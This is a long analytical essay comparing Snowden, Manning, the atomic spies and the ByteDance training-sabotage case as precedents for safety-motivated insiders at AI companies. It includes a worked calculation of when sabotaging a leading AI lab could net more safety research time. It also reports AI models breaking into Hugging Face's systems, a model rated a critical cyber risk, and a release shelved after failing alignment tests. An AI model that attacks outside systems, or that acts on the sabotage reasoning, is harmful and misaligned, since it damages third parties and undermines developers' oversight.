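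Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, but surveillance can continue until existing court approvals run out, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026). Sledge's *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (2026) gives that date as 17 March 2027. The lapse followed a collapse in Democratic support after President Trump chose a loyalist with a background in mortgages as temporary head of the intelligence agencies, and should not be credited to Snowden. Senior members of both parties want to bring the law back.

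### Serious harm, or no other way?

Officials have always said that both leaks did serious harm. The Pentagon reviewed more than 740,000 pages after Manning's leak, and BuzzFeed News' *Here Are The Never-Before-Seen US Government Damage Reports* describes the findings. In one assessment, reviewers expected no "significant impact" on US operations in Afghanistan. But the reviewers thought the leak could do "serious damage" to informants, and that it had put Afghans and Iraqis who worked with the Americans at increased risk. At Manning's sentencing, the general who had led the review could not name anyone the enemy had killed because of the documents, though the increased risk was itself a harm.

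The damage from Snowden's leak is harder to judge. A document held by the National Security Archive shows that the Pentagon set up a second task force in July 2013, but the government has kept most of its findings secret. In 2016 the House Intelligence Committee said that most of the documents Snowden took concerned military and intelligence programmes and had nothing to do with individual privacy. Journalists published only a small part of what he took. Outsiders can't check how much foreign governments learned, and officials with access to that information have an interest in a high estimate.

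Snowden's defenders reply that no internal channel would have worked. A complaint about an illegal programme normally goes to someone who doesn't know about it or has failed to stop it, but senior officials, the intelligence committees and the secret court had all approved the collection of phone records. In March 2013 Senator Ron Wyden publicly asked the director of national intelligence whether the NSA collected data on millions of Americans, and the director said it did not do so knowingly. Wyden had learned the truth from secret briefings but was not allowed to reveal it. If a senator on the intelligence committee couldn't start a public debate, a contractor had little chance. Contractors were also poorly protected until 2018, when Congress extended whistleblower protection to those who work for intelligence agencies.

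Snowden says he raised his worries with colleagues and superiors. The NSA says it found only one relevant email, which asked a question about legal authority. The defenders' argument doesn't depend on who is right, because the people who could have acted on a complaint already knew what he would have told them. That argument is convincing for the disclosure of the Verizon order, but much weaker for the copying of documents about foreign military targets, or for Manning's release of more cables than one person could have read.

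### Applying the four tests

Staff monitoring is the consequence that can be traced most firmly to the leaks. WikiLeaks began publishing the diplomatic cables on 28 November 2010, and three days later the White House announced in *U.S. Government Mitigation Efforts in Light of the Recent Unlawful Disclosure* (2010) that it was working on safeguards to prevent another such disclosure. Its fact sheet on the 2011 order, *Safeguarding the U.S. Government's Classified Information and Networks*, says that a committee formed because of WikiLeaks proposed the new structure. Blaming a leaker was convenient for the government, so this explanation would not be enough alone. But policy had been moving in the other direction for nine years, as agencies tried to share more information after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The monitoring programme has also lasted, and the government issued a new edition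 of its guide, the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Insider Threat Guide* (2024), thirteen years after the order.

Taylor and Landay mention a second cause, an Army major's murder of 13 people at Fort Hood in 2009. That probably explains why the 2012 policy also covers violence, but it doesn't explain the monitoring of classified networks.

The NSA's cuts to its system administrators were only partly a response to Snowden's leak. Alexander said the agency had started the cuts before the leak and then made them a higher priority, according to Nextgov's *NSA Will Replace Potential Snowdens With Computers* (2013). The rule about working in pairs is easier to attribute to Snowden, because the agency introduced it within weeks of the leak and aimed it at people with his job.

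**Continuous vetting** has the weakest link to either leak. A presidential order called for it in 2008. In September 2013 a contractor with a clearance shot and killed 12 people at the Washington Navy Yard, which gave officials another strong reason to stop waiting years between background checks. The leaks may have helped get continuous vetting funded.

**The end of bulk collection** passes all four tests. In 2011, while the programme was still secret, Congress extended Section 215 unchanged for four years. When the law next came up for renewal, in 2015, the public knew about the programme and Congress ended it. The ban on bulk collection is still in force. Eric Holder, who was attorney general when prosecutors charged Snowden, said in 2016 that Snowden had broken the law and should face consequences, but had performed a "public service" by starting the debate.

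Manning's leak therefore accounts for most of the lasting harm, and Snowden's for most of the gain. This is partly luck, because much of the system for monitoring staff already existed when Snowden leaked. But he also exposed a specific programme that a court could rule illegal and that depended on a law with an expiry date. Manning's documents revealed a great deal about two wars, but no single practice that a judge or legislator could easily stop.

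### How a private company differs

Someone who leaks from an AI company usually risks dismissal and a lawsuit, and is much less likely to go to prison than someone who leaks classified information. The Espionage Act covers information about national defence, and most of what AI companies keep confidential falls outside it. Stealing trade secrets is a federal crime, but the main offence requires an intention to give someone other than the owner an economic benefit, which a researcher who gives a newspaper a worrying test result is unlikely to have. Since 2016, federal law has also protected people who confidentially give a trade secret to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law.

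This difference is shrinking for companies that do classified work. The Defense Department told its contractors about the coming requirements in DCSA's *Information on Pending Insider-Threat Program Requirements for Industry*, and since 2016 companies with access to classified information have had to run their own insider threat programmes. An AI company that takes on secret military projects brings some of its staff under these rules.

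Companies have a financial reason not to copy the government's methods in full. In *Protecting Against Leakers*, Schneier estimates that making people work in pairs can double personnel costs. He also warns that strict access limits hamper an organisation whose needs keep changing.

Few outsiders can restrain a company that decides to spy on its staff. The constitutional ban on unreasonable searches binds the government but not private employers. A company doesn't need an inspector general, and it can monitor work email without publishing its rules, so the public learned of OpenAI's tool for tracing leaks only from another leak. The lack of outside checks also limits what a leak can achieve. When Snowden leaked his documents, US courts and Congress already had power over the NSA and needed only to use it. If a leaked document shows an AI company doing something dangerous but legal, legislators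 have to pass a new law before anyone can force the company to stop.

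## Atomic secrets, loyalty checks and the scientists who wanted arms control

Several scientists who worked on the first atomic bombs gave secrets to the Soviet Union, rather than to the public as Manning and Snowden did, and some of them thought this would make the world safer. Many of their colleagues also feared an arms race but responded lawfully, by campaigning for international control of atomic energy. Politicians and security officials then spent years investigating some of these campaigners, who had leaked nothing. If the spying caused those investigations, they would be the obvious precedent for any future case in which leaks at AI companies turn the authorities against lawful critics.

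### Fuchs and Hall

Klaus Fuchs was a German physicist and communist who fled to Britain in 1933. He joined the British atomic project in 1941 and moved in 1943 to the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build the bomb. The National Archives' *Klaus Fuchs confesses* reproduces part of the confession he signed on 27 January 1950. He said he had at first meant only to tell the Soviets that the work was going on, but they asked for details and he agreed. He described as "the worst I have done" passing on the principle of the plutonium bomb from Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory where scientists designed the bomb.

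His motives were mainly political. The Federation of American Scientists quotes him as saying that he had "complete confidence in Russian policy" when he began, and that he believed the Western Allies were deliberately letting Russia and Germany fight to the death. He later doubted Soviet policy and held some information back. He last handed over secrets in early 1949.

Theodore Hall was 19, and the youngest physicist on the Manhattan Project, when he approached a Soviet contact in New York in the autumn of 1944. The essay *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* quotes Soviet intelligence notes on his reasons. He said the Soviet Union was "the only country that could be trusted with such a terrible thing", and wanted to make sure nobody could blackmail it at a peace conference.

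More than fifty years later, Hall stressed something else in a written statement quoted in The Spokesman-Review's *Suspected Spy Tells Story After 50 Years*. He said he had worried about "the dangers of an American monopoly of atomic weapons" if a depression followed the war. He had feared that the United States might turn fascist. Hall had reason to flatter the Soviets in 1944 and to play down his communism in the 1990s, so neither account is completely reliable, but he talked about the balance of power in both.

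Fuchs was serving a foreign state he believed in, so he was not a safety-motivated insider. Hall comes closer to being one, and Alan Nunn May perhaps closer still. Nunn May, a British physicist, gave the Soviets information and a tiny sample of enriched uranium while working in Canada. He called his spying "a contribution I could make to the safety of mankind", and he stopped meeting Soviet agents partly because international control of atomic energy had begun to look possible. But he was also a communist, and nobody can now say which motive was stronger.

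### How much time the Soviet Union gained

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after the United States. It copied the American plutonium design, which two spies had supplied separately. The design was particularly useful because the Western Allies had bought up most of the world's high-quality uranium ore, and a simpler bomb would have needed more enriched uranium than the Soviets could easily make. The project's leaders had reason to expect execution if the test failed, and having two matching versions reassured them that the FBI had not planted a fake.

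The historian David Holloway, quoted in *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, says the best estimates suggest that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without any spies, which would mean that espionage saved it two to three years. FAS cites estimates of about two years. Another historian, Michael Gordin, thinks it is an open question whether the Soviets saved any time, because they checked everything the spies sent so laboriously, but he says they "surely saved much uncertainty". The essay favors Holloway's estimate because checking a design is normally easier than inventing one, but admits that his figure seems to be a subjective guess.

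American forecasts are poor evidence of how much time spying saved the Soviets. Houghton writes that experts in Washington had agreed on 1953 as the earliest probable date for a Soviet bomb, which would make the saving almost four years. But Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* reports that estimates made just after the war ranged from two years to 20 years to never, and even without spies, the 1949 test would have surprised anyone who underrated Soviet physicists. The Soviets also learned from a public source. On 11 August 1945 the United States published the Smyth Report, an official account of how it had built the bomb, and Soviet engineers used it as a textbook. Historians are also still finding spies. The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019) describes the discovery of Oscar Seborer, who had passed on information about the bomb's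 design.

It is even less clear whether the gain made anyone safer. Hall later suggested that without a Soviet bomb, the United States might have dropped one on China, though he admitted this was "purely hypothetical". FAS points out that the West turned out not to be inclined to exploit its monopoly. The earlier Soviet bomb may also have done harm. Stalin refused to back a North Korean invasion of the South in 1948 because he feared American intervention, but he agreed in 1950, partly because he thought his own bomb would keep the Americans out. If Holloway's dates are right, he would not have had one by then without the spies.

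### Secrecy before anyone had heard of Fuchs

The first atomic spy scandal began in Canada, where a Soviet defector's information exposed Nunn May. He confessed in February 1946 and received a ten-year sentence in May. Congress was then drafting the Atomic Energy Act, which it passed that August. It put atomic energy under civilian control, as many scientists had wanted, but it also made information about nuclear weapons secret by default and stopped the United States from sharing it even with Britain.

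The scandal may well have hardened these rules, though an earlier bill that scientists had opposed also contained strict secrecy provisions. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* cites research suggesting that Nunn May's exposure also made governments less likely to hand control of nuclear weapons to an international body. This would be backlash in the strictest sense, because he had hoped for that kind of control.

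In June 1946, as the House of Representatives began debating the Act, its Committee on Un-American Activities (HUAC) started investigating politically active scientists at Oak Ridge, one of the project's main sites. J. Parnell Thomas, a Republican who opposed civilian control, complained in a magazine that scientists had "a weakness for attending meetings, signing petitions" and joining groups that he considered communist fronts. *Edward Condon and the Cold War Politics of Loyalty* (Wang, 2001) describes the campaign against the scientists and its results. In March 1947 President Truman's administration began a loyalty programme that required all federal employees to pass a loyalty check or lose their jobs.

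### The repeated clearing of Edward Condon

Edward Condon, a physicist who ran the government's National Bureau of Standards, went through this system repeatedly. He had worked at Los Alamos for six weeks in 1943 and resigned after clashing with General Leslie Groves, the Manhattan Project's military head, over security policy and living conditions. After the war he helped draft the Atomic Energy Act and called for scientific cooperation with the Soviet Union. He argued that secrecy could not preserve an advantage for long, because foreign scientists would make the same discoveries, and that trying to keep a monopoly bred suspicion between countries.

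On 1 March 1948 HUAC, which Thomas now chaired, called Condon "one of the weakest links in our atomic security". Its case rested on his associations, such as his membership of a society that exchanged openly available research with Soviet scientists, and it did not accuse him of any specific offence. It noted that his security clearance was still pending, though the delay was due to a routine backlog. It also quoted an FBI letter saying that he had been in contact with an alleged spy, but left out the next sentence, which said there was no evidence that their contacts were related to espionage.

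The Commerce Department had cleared Condon six days earlier, and the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the new civilian agency, cleared him later that year. In 1951 the government revised its loyalty rules and reviewed him again, and he left for a job in industry. The Navy granted him a clearance in June 1954 and revoked it in October, after a newspaper reported the clearance. By then four boards had cleared him. Condon gave up, saying he was unwilling to go through "a potentially indefinite series of reviews and re-reviews". New York University then withdrew an offer to chair its physics department, amid rumours that hiring him would cost it federal funding.

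Wang judges that Condon's career and reputation survived. Condon had advantages that few other scientists had, including a president who defended him in public. But even he could never get a final clearance, because each new board could start his case over.

### Britain after the confession

News of Fuchs's arrest broke on 3 February 1950, and on 1 March a judge sentenced him to 14 years in prison. The United States, Britain and Canada suspended their talks on atomic cooperation. Historians disagree about how much the arrest mattered. *‘What did you do to them Klaus?’* (Kassimeris and Price, 2023) calls its effect on relations between Britain and the United States "hugely detrimental", whereas *What’s the Context?* (2020), by the British Foreign Office's historians, concludes that the fundamentals of atomic cooperation did not change. The second view is more convincing, because American law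 had blocked most sharing since 1946. The arrest probably delayed the return of sharing. Britain and the United States signed an agreement to exchange nuclear information again in 1958.

The effects were easier to see inside Britain. On 5 April 1950 Prime Minister Clement Attlee set up a committee on positive vetting, which meant investigating whether a person was reliable instead of only checking the files for something against them. That November ministers approved positive vetting for about 1,000 sensitive posts.

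Kassimeris and Price used the files of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, to trace what happened to scientists who knew Fuchs or had foreign backgrounds. Rudolf Peierls, a refugee from Germany, had recruited Fuchs and vouched for him. MI5 intercepted Peierls's letters, tapped his phone and came to believe he was loyal. But the Americans had doubts, and in 1957 Peierls lost his access to classified documents at Harwell, Britain's atomic research centre, where he was a consultant. Officials told him the reason was "administrative convenience". He resigned and did not return until 1963.

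Boris Davison, a mathematician at Harwell, had parents living in the Soviet Union, and MI5 feared that Moscow might use them to pressure him. The officers who questioned him thought he was honest, and Attlee personally took responsibility for keeping him on. But in 1953 Winston Churchill's government moved him to a university, and a newspaper reported that he had been "banished". MI5 could never prove that someone was not a Soviet agent. In 1956 an official inquiry recommended that in doubtful cases the government should favour the state over the individual.

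MI5 also tapped the office phones of the Atomic Scientists Association, where British scientists debated nuclear policy, because some of its members were communists. Peierls's wife, Genia, had foreseen much of this in a letter to Fuchs in prison. She wrote that scientists would now be suspected even by their friends, "because if you could, why not they".

### Oppenheimer's hearing

J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos during the war, later pressed for an international organisation to control atomic energy. In 1954 the AEC held a hearing and revoked his security clearance. Atomic Archive's *The Red Scare* lists the grounds as unreliability, failure to support the hydrogen bomb and left-wing ties going back to the 1930s. Linder (2020), in *The Security Hearing of J. Robert Oppenheimer (1954)*, stresses that no court convicted him of a crime and that he lost only his clearance. But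 advising on weapons was part of his job, and his opinion of one was among the grounds, so other advisers had good reason to think their own advice could be held against them.

Oppenheimer had himself helped investigators against colleagues. *Oppenheimer–Condon–Peters* (2025), a history published by the American Institute of Physics, recounts that during the war he told a security officer that his former students Bernard Peters and David Bohm were "truly dangerous". He confirmed this to HUAC in a closed session in June 1949, and someone leaked his testimony to a newspaper in the city where Peters taught. Condon wrote to Oppenheimer that it looked as though Oppenheimer thought he could "buy immunity" by informing. Oppenheimer partly retracted his remarks, and at his own hearing five years later the board treated the retraction as a sign that others could coerce him.

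Peters kept his university post but struggled to get permission to travel, and he moved to India in 1951. Bohm and several other former students lost their jobs in physics. Kaiser (2007), in *"Atomic Secrets," Physicists, and the Cold War*, counts more than a dozen cases against theoretical physicists between 1948 and 1954, all connected to Oppenheimer. Knowing him seems to have put them at more risk than their handling of secrets.

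### Joseph Rotblat's departure

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, had much the same worry as Hall at about the same time. He had joined the project because he feared that Germany would build a bomb first. In March 1944 he heard Groves say over dinner that the project's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. By the end of the year it was clear that the Germans had abandoned their own bomb project, and he asked for permission to leave.

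Rotblat recalled some forty years later, in *Rotblat Account*, that the laboratory's intelligence chief responded with a thick file accusing him of spying. According to the file, he planned to return to England, parachute into Soviet-held Poland and hand over the secrets of the bomb. He had broken a security rule by meeting someone in Santa Fe, for reasons unconnected with the project, but agents had invented the rest. He could disprove their claims because they had included dates. The intelligence chief admitted that the file was worthless but still forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving. Rotblat agreed to say that he was worried about his wife in Poland, and he sailed on Christmas Eve.

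Rotblat's resignation, which nobody could explain, had no visible effect on the project. His influence came later, from public work. He helped found the Atomic Scientists Association and organised a travelling exhibition on atomic energy. With the philosopher Bertrand Russell, he went on to help start the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed disarmament. He and Pugwash shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize. A direct comparison with Hall would be unfair, since Hall wanted quick results and Rotblat's approach took decades. But Rotblat's example shows that someone with Hall's fears had another option, even if security officers treated Rotblat as a spy for taking it.

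### What the spies caused

The loyalty programme began almost three years before Fuchs confessed, so his exposure cannot have caused it. Hall's exposure also came too late, because American codebreakers identified him only in 1950. The government never charged him because it did not want to reveal that it could read Soviet messages, and the public learned what he had done only in 1995. Of the three, only Nunn May was exposed early enough, and a British physicist's spying in Canada is an unlikely reason for checking the loyalty of every American civil servant.

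HUAC also pursued screenwriters and trade unionists, who had no atomic secrets to give away. This suggests that the Cold War and party politics would have produced much of the screening even without atomic spies. Rotblat's file shows that security officers suspected dissenting scientists before any atomic spy had been caught. Thomas also had his own reasons for attacking Condon, since his committee was asking for a record budget of $200,000, double the previous year's. The House approved it by an overwhelming majority.

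The Fuchs case probably made the backlash worse from 1950. Senator Joseph McCarthy gave his first major speech about communist infiltration days after Fuchs's arrest, and Kassimeris and Price quote a historian who calls the timing no coincidence. But the Soviet atomic test of 1949 had already alarmed Americans. The spies may be partly to blame for that alarm, indirectly, if they brought the test forward. The reported grounds for revoking Oppenheimer's security clearance concerned his own opinions and past, and did not mention Fuchs.

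Britain's positive vetting is much easier to trace to Fuchs. Attlee set up the committee five weeks after the trial, and his government wanted to convince the Americans that it could keep secrets. But in July 1946 a senior MI5 officer already wanted informants in every laboratory doing atomic work, and in 1948 Harwell sacked three junior researchers over communist connections. Kassimeris and Price call Fuchs a "catalyst", which seems about right.

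Fuchs and Nunn May were British scientists, yet Britain had no equivalent of McCarthy, and officials there usually acted discreetly. So the size of the backlash depended less on how much damage a spy had done than on whether politicians could gain from it. The controls also lasted. The historian Alex Wellerstein, quoted in *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, warns other scientific fields that "once the controls come in, they don't go away fast". The insider threat programmes that followed WikiLeaks added to a clearance system that was already more than sixty years old.

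### Lessons for AI, and their limits

*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* argues that people who fear AI have a reason to oppose spying between AI developers, even if they don't care which developer wins. It relies on Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman's mathematical model of an AI race, in which a team can speed up by neglecting safety. In the model, disaster is most likely when the teams are hostile, close together and aware of each other's progress. Successful spying narrows the gap and reveals a rival's progress, and spying that is discovered makes the teams more hostile.

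In a second model, by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, closing the gap can sometimes make a race safer, because a team that is far behind may decide that reckless speed is its only chance. The essay acknowledges this but gives more weight to the extra hostility. A reader also objected in a comment that if teams could learn nothing about their rivals, the leading team would not know it was ahead and would have no reason to think it could safely slow down.

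How much a spy could give away depends on where progress in AI comes from. Hall's first description of the plutonium bomb's principle fitted on a piece of paper, and one person could likewise give away a great deal if AI progress depends on a few clever ideas. If AI improves mainly because companies train larger models on more chips, there are fewer such secrets to steal, though engineering details would still help a rival.

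The essay also warns that countermeasures can do harm. Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to notice that an AI system is pursuing the wrong goals. Background checks could hurt the most careful companies most, because less careful competitors would hire the people those companies rejected. The essay cites the deportation of Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born aerospace engineer, as an example of a policy that backfired. The United States deported him after unproven allegations of spying, and he went on to build missiles for China. Rejecting Soviet sympathisers could also have deprived the Manhattan Project of some of the world's best scientists, and fewer than 0.1 percent of its employees were spies.

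This warning is plausible, but for AI it remains a prediction, because the evidence that AI companies reject safety-minded applicants is only anecdotal. Private companies also differ from a wartime government project. The penalties for leaking are lower, so more people are tempted to leak for money. An AI researcher who loses one job can often find another at a competitor, whereas a physicist without a clearance was shut out of all secret work.

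Hall's reasoning does not apply well to AI. He expected two countries with atomic bombs to deter each other. If the danger is that people will lose control of an AI system, giving the same system to a second company does nothing to restrain the first and creates another place where people could lose control of it. An insider who fears this has more reason to go to a regulator or a newspaper than to a competitor.

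Thomas could make scientists who wanted arms control look disloyal because the Soviet Union was recruiting spies and some of the campaigners were communists. AI safety advocates have no such link to a rival state, so it would be harder to convince people that they are disloyal. That would become much easier if an insider gave a company's models to a foreign government, whatever the motive.

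## Sabotage inside AI companies and how much delay it could buy

Unlike the atomic spies, who helped a rival catch up, a safety-motivated saboteur at an AI company would try to slow a developer down. The closest known case is the ByteDance intern accused in 2024 of disrupting his colleagues' model training. He wasn't trying to make AI safer, but his case gives some idea of how much damage one insider can do and what happens to him afterwards.

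### The ByteDance intern

ByteDance dismissed the intern in August 2024, and the story spread on Chinese social media that October. In an internal notice in November, the company said he had disrupted his team's training tasks in June and July because he was frustrated with how the team allocated resources (Xu, 2024, *ByteDance Seeks Over USD1.1 Million From Ex-Intern*).

The intern now admits interfering but disputes the motive. 凤凰网's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg article, says he described it as a "vigilante act" against another intern, meant to free up computing power for other researchers. On either account, he acted on a grievance about his team, not out of concern for AI safety.

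Nobody has established how much damage the ByteDance intern did. Social media posts claimed that he had affected more than 8,000 chips and cost the company up to $10 million. The headline of *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who 'maliciously interfered'* (Rogelberg, 2024) gives the $10 million as fact, but the article traces it to those posts. ByteDance called the rumours "seriously exaggerated" and said its commercial projects and large models had not suffered. A month later it sued him for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. Neither its denial nor the sum it sued for is very reliable, because ByteDance had reason to play down the damage to customers and exaggerate it in court.

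The two sides also disagree about how long the disruption lasted, according to 凤凰网's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026). The intern said in a podcast interview that he had intervened about five times over roughly ten days. People who worked on the affected projects wrote in a document, which three of them signed, that the disruption lasted four months and affected two projects, including a video model that mattered to the company's strategy. They have a stake in the dispute, but they were in a position to know, and the intern has an obvious reason to play down what he did.

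Even if the colleagues are right about four months of disruption, it would not have delayed the work by a full four months, because the team kept working, though its members lost a lot of time hunting for intermittent faults. Neither side has said how much later the video model was finished as a result. The lost time probably did not slow the world's most advanced AI, because ByteDance was not in the lead. Its chief executive had implied that January that the company was late to generative AI and had fallen behind ChatGPT.

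### What happened to him

ByteDance reported the intern to his university and to two anti-fraud alliances, through which companies share information about misconduct. Mo and Goh (2024) noted that it was unusual for a Chinese company to sue an intern, especially for so much money. People inside ByteDance said the company sued because the intern had repeatedly denied responsibility and blamed another intern, and because it wanted to deter others from similar sabotage, according to 凤凰网's *被字节开除的实习生、北大博士田柯宇，在世界模型领域创业* (2026).

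The court ordered him to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract, but rejected ByteDance's claim for 8 million and its demand for a public apology. He also had to forfeit his wages, though it is unclear whether the 500,000 yuan includes them. ByteDance appealed, and the appeal was still pending in mid-October 2026.

His career recovered quickly. In December 2024, days after the court accepted the lawsuit, a paper he had led while at ByteDance reportedly won a Best Paper award at NeurIPS, one of the most prestigious AI conferences (TechNode (2024)). By October 2026 investors had put nearly $30 million into his AI start-up at a valuation of $200 million.

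Few saboteurs could count on a prize like that. An investor could also attribute his behaviour to a quarrel between interns and still believe that he wanted to build AI. Someone who had damaged a model because she thought it should not exist would find it much harder to convince her next employer of that.

Other saboteurs may also face prison. IT之家's *北京首例“破坏人工智能模型刑事案件”宣判* (2026) reports Beijing's first criminal case over damage to AI models. An engineer halted another department's AI projects in September 2024. He was sentenced to five years and ten months in prison and must pay his company about 204,000 yuan. A higher court rejected his appeal in June 2026. The report gives no motive, so this case doesn't show how a court would treat a political motive either.

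There is little sign that the ByteDance case caused a wider backlash. 凤凰网 concluded that research teams can't rely on trust alone to protect shared systems, but it reported no new restrictions on ByteDance's staff. The case also doesn't help estimate how much sabotage would politically discredit people who worry about AI, because nobody could blame the intern's acts on them.

### A sum for the delay

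Sabotage might delay AI progress only a little, though delay is the usual argument for it. Suppose a saboteur delays the leading company by d months, and its nearest rival is g months behind. The rival keeps working, so it reaches the leader's next milestone g months after the leader would have without the sabotage. The sabotage therefore delays the frontier (the most capable AI anyone has) by at most d or g months, whichever is smaller.

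If, for illustration, d is 3 and g is 2, the frontier slips by two months. In the third month the leader is still recovering but the rival has caught up, so the extra damage changes only which company is ahead.

Now suppose the companies discover the sabotage and respond with security measures that slow safety research by 10 percent for two years. Safety research loses 10 percent of 24 months, or 2.4 months of work. The sabotage had gained it two months, so the net loss is 0.4 months.

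Outsiders can't measure the real gap directly, because they see only released models. In December 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all had models near the frontier, so a gap of about one month seems a fair guess, and anything from zero to three months is plausible. The same sabotage leaves safety research 1.4 months worse off if the gap is one month, but 0.6 months better off if it is three. A wider gap would not improve on that, since the saboteur delayed the leader by only three months.

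The limit set by g assumes that the rival's schedule stays the same. The rival might instead speed up, for instance by hiring the leader's frustrated engineers, or slow down if it depends on copying the leader. If it slows down, the frontier could be delayed by more than g, though never by more than d.

A lead also helps safety, because a company that is two months ahead can spend two months on extra testing without falling behind. Sabotage uses up that lead and gives managers more reason to cut corners. If the leader is also the more careful company, losing the lead could easily matter more than the 0.4 months.

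### When the sum favours delay

The result is different if dangerous AI is close, because most of the two-year slowdown then falls too late to matter. If such a system would arrive in 12 months and sabotage delays it to 14, safety researchers working at 90% of their normal speed would do the equivalent of 12.6 months of work before it arrives, compared with 12 months without sabotage. A two-month delay increases the total safety work done if the system would otherwise arrive in less than 18 months. For a one-month delay, the cut-off is nine months. People who expect dangerous AI very soon therefore have the strongest case for delay, at least in theory.

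The loss is also smaller if only one company adopts the security measures. If that company does a third of the world's safety research, the loss is 0.8 months instead of 2.4, and the saboteur has a net gain of 1.2 months. But other companies would probably adopt them too, since they would all have to wonder whether they employed someone similar.

Undetected sabotage would provoke no response, but a saboteur can't count on going undetected. The ByteDance team found the cause by chance. The calculation also assumes that she damages only work that makes AI more capable. The same computers and code often serve both capabilities and safety research, so she could spoil a safety test without knowing it. A delayed model that passed a faulty safety test would be more dangerous than a properly tested one released on time.

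### What security costs safety research

The 10 percent in the calculation is a guess, but strict security probably does slow safety research. Much of that research consists of testing the strongest available model for bad behaviour or trying to get past its safeguards. Strict security limits who can do this, because each additional person with access is another possible thief or saboteur.

Everyday restrictions add up to delays. A researcher may have to wait for approval before each experiment or each new tool. She may be unable to take detailed results out of a secured system in case they reveal too much about the model, which would be a particular problem for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Access limits like OpenAI's would also cut her off from other teams' results. If she could no longer use the newest models as assistants, she would lose a growing source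 of help.

All of this slows capability research too. If every leading company tightened its security and both kinds of research slowed by 10 percent, dangerous AI would arrive later by about as much time as safety research had lost, so the saboteur would still have gained two months. If only the sabotaged company slowed down, its rival would still build dangerous AI on schedule, and the leader's extra delay would gain no time.

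The effect then depends on whether tighter security hinders safety research more than product work. It probably does, because a company short of time will give access first to the teams building its next product. But this is an argument from incentives, and nobody seems to have measured the difference.

Some of the 2.4 months would be well spent, since strong security also guards against theft and against attackers who might tamper with the system that monitors a dangerous model. If a company needed the measures anyway, sabotage only made it adopt them sooner, and the only time lost is what it spends on measures beyond those good security requires.

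### Delays and scrutiny without sabotage

After its models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks, the first time it had done so over safety. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports that the company's largest planned runs of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, were still on hold on 18 August. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued. OpenAI also introduced safeguards that increase the computing needed for parts of its training by about 20 percent on average.

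OpenAI's internal testing and written safety policy contributed to the safeguards, as did the public embarrassment of the break-in. OpenAI said the safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". It had also found that an unreleased model called Astra posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk under the policy, which committed the company to pause development at that point.

Two weeks is less than the three months in the sum, and a rival can overtake a company that pauses voluntarily as easily as one that is sabotaged. But OpenAI could choose what to stop, so it held back its most powerful training while its evaluations continued. It could also ask other companies to pause. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, said the industry needed tools for coordinating such pauses "across labs and across countries". If the rivals agree to pause too, g no longer limits the delay. A saboteur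 can't make such an agreement, and if her company finds out what she did, it may trust the others less.

OpenAI then shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). A later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, so the public may have waited only a few weeks longer. Shelving a release also doesn't stop a company from using the model internally or training the next one. Still, employees doing their jobs kept a model with known faults away from customers.

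The US Federal Trade Commission also began investigating Anthropic and OpenAI that summer. It sent both companies subpoenas, reportedly for documents about safety incidents and safeguards, according to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). With subpoenas, the agency can demand documents that a leaker has never seen. But it may keep what it finds confidential, and its remit under consumer protection law is whether companies treated consumers unfairly or deceived them, which leaves out many of the dangers that worry safety-minded staff.

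The events of 2026 weaken the claim that only sabotage can slow a leading company. Both of OpenAI's decisions relied on internal tests that its managers believed, and managers would have less reason to believe such tests if they suspected that someone on the staff was tampering with models. But these events don't show that the system works without insiders breaking rules. OpenAI paused only after its models had attacked another company, and executives had dismissed security warnings from two employees months earlier.

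### How Congress answered ideological sabotage

American lawmakers have dealt with ideological sabotage before. From the 1980s, some animal rights activists broke into laboratories and farms, released animals and destroyed equipment. In 1992, Congress made it a specific federal crime to physically disrupt such businesses. Activists later put pressure on Huntingdon Life Sciences, which tested products on animals, by targeting its suppliers, its investors and their staff, some of whom they harassed at home. Congress responded with the Animal Enterprise Terrorism Act of 2006, which extended the law to attacks on anyone connected with an animal business.

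The Act sets penalties partly by economic damage, with up to 20 years in prison for damage above $1 million. The damage can include lost profits and the cost of repeating an interrupted experiment. A similar law for AI companies would presumably count the cost of repeating a spoiled training run. ByteDance's claim of $1.1 million would have been enough for the 20-year maximum under such a law if a court had accepted it.

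The Act also treats disclosure differently from sabotage. Its definition of economic damage excludes lawful disruption, such as a boycott, that results from the public's reaction to information about a business. An activist who published evidence of cruelty would not be liable under the Act for lost customers, although she might have broken other laws to get the evidence.

Critics feared that calling the offence terrorism would scare people away from lawful protest. Five activists challenged the Act in court, saying it had deterred them in this way. In 2014 a federal appeals court dismissed their case, *Blum v. Holder*, because it found their fear of prosecution too speculative. The court ruled only on whether the five could sue, so the case doesn't show how many other people the Act deterred.

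A single act of sabotage by an AI researcher might not produce a new law. Most of the activists against animal testing were outsiders, and Congress acted after many years of break-ins, arson and threats. But the government now sees AI as far more strategically important than animal testing companies were, so lawmakers might need less provocation to protect it.

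## Threats and attacks on OpenAI in 2025 and 2026 and the blame placed on AI safety advocates

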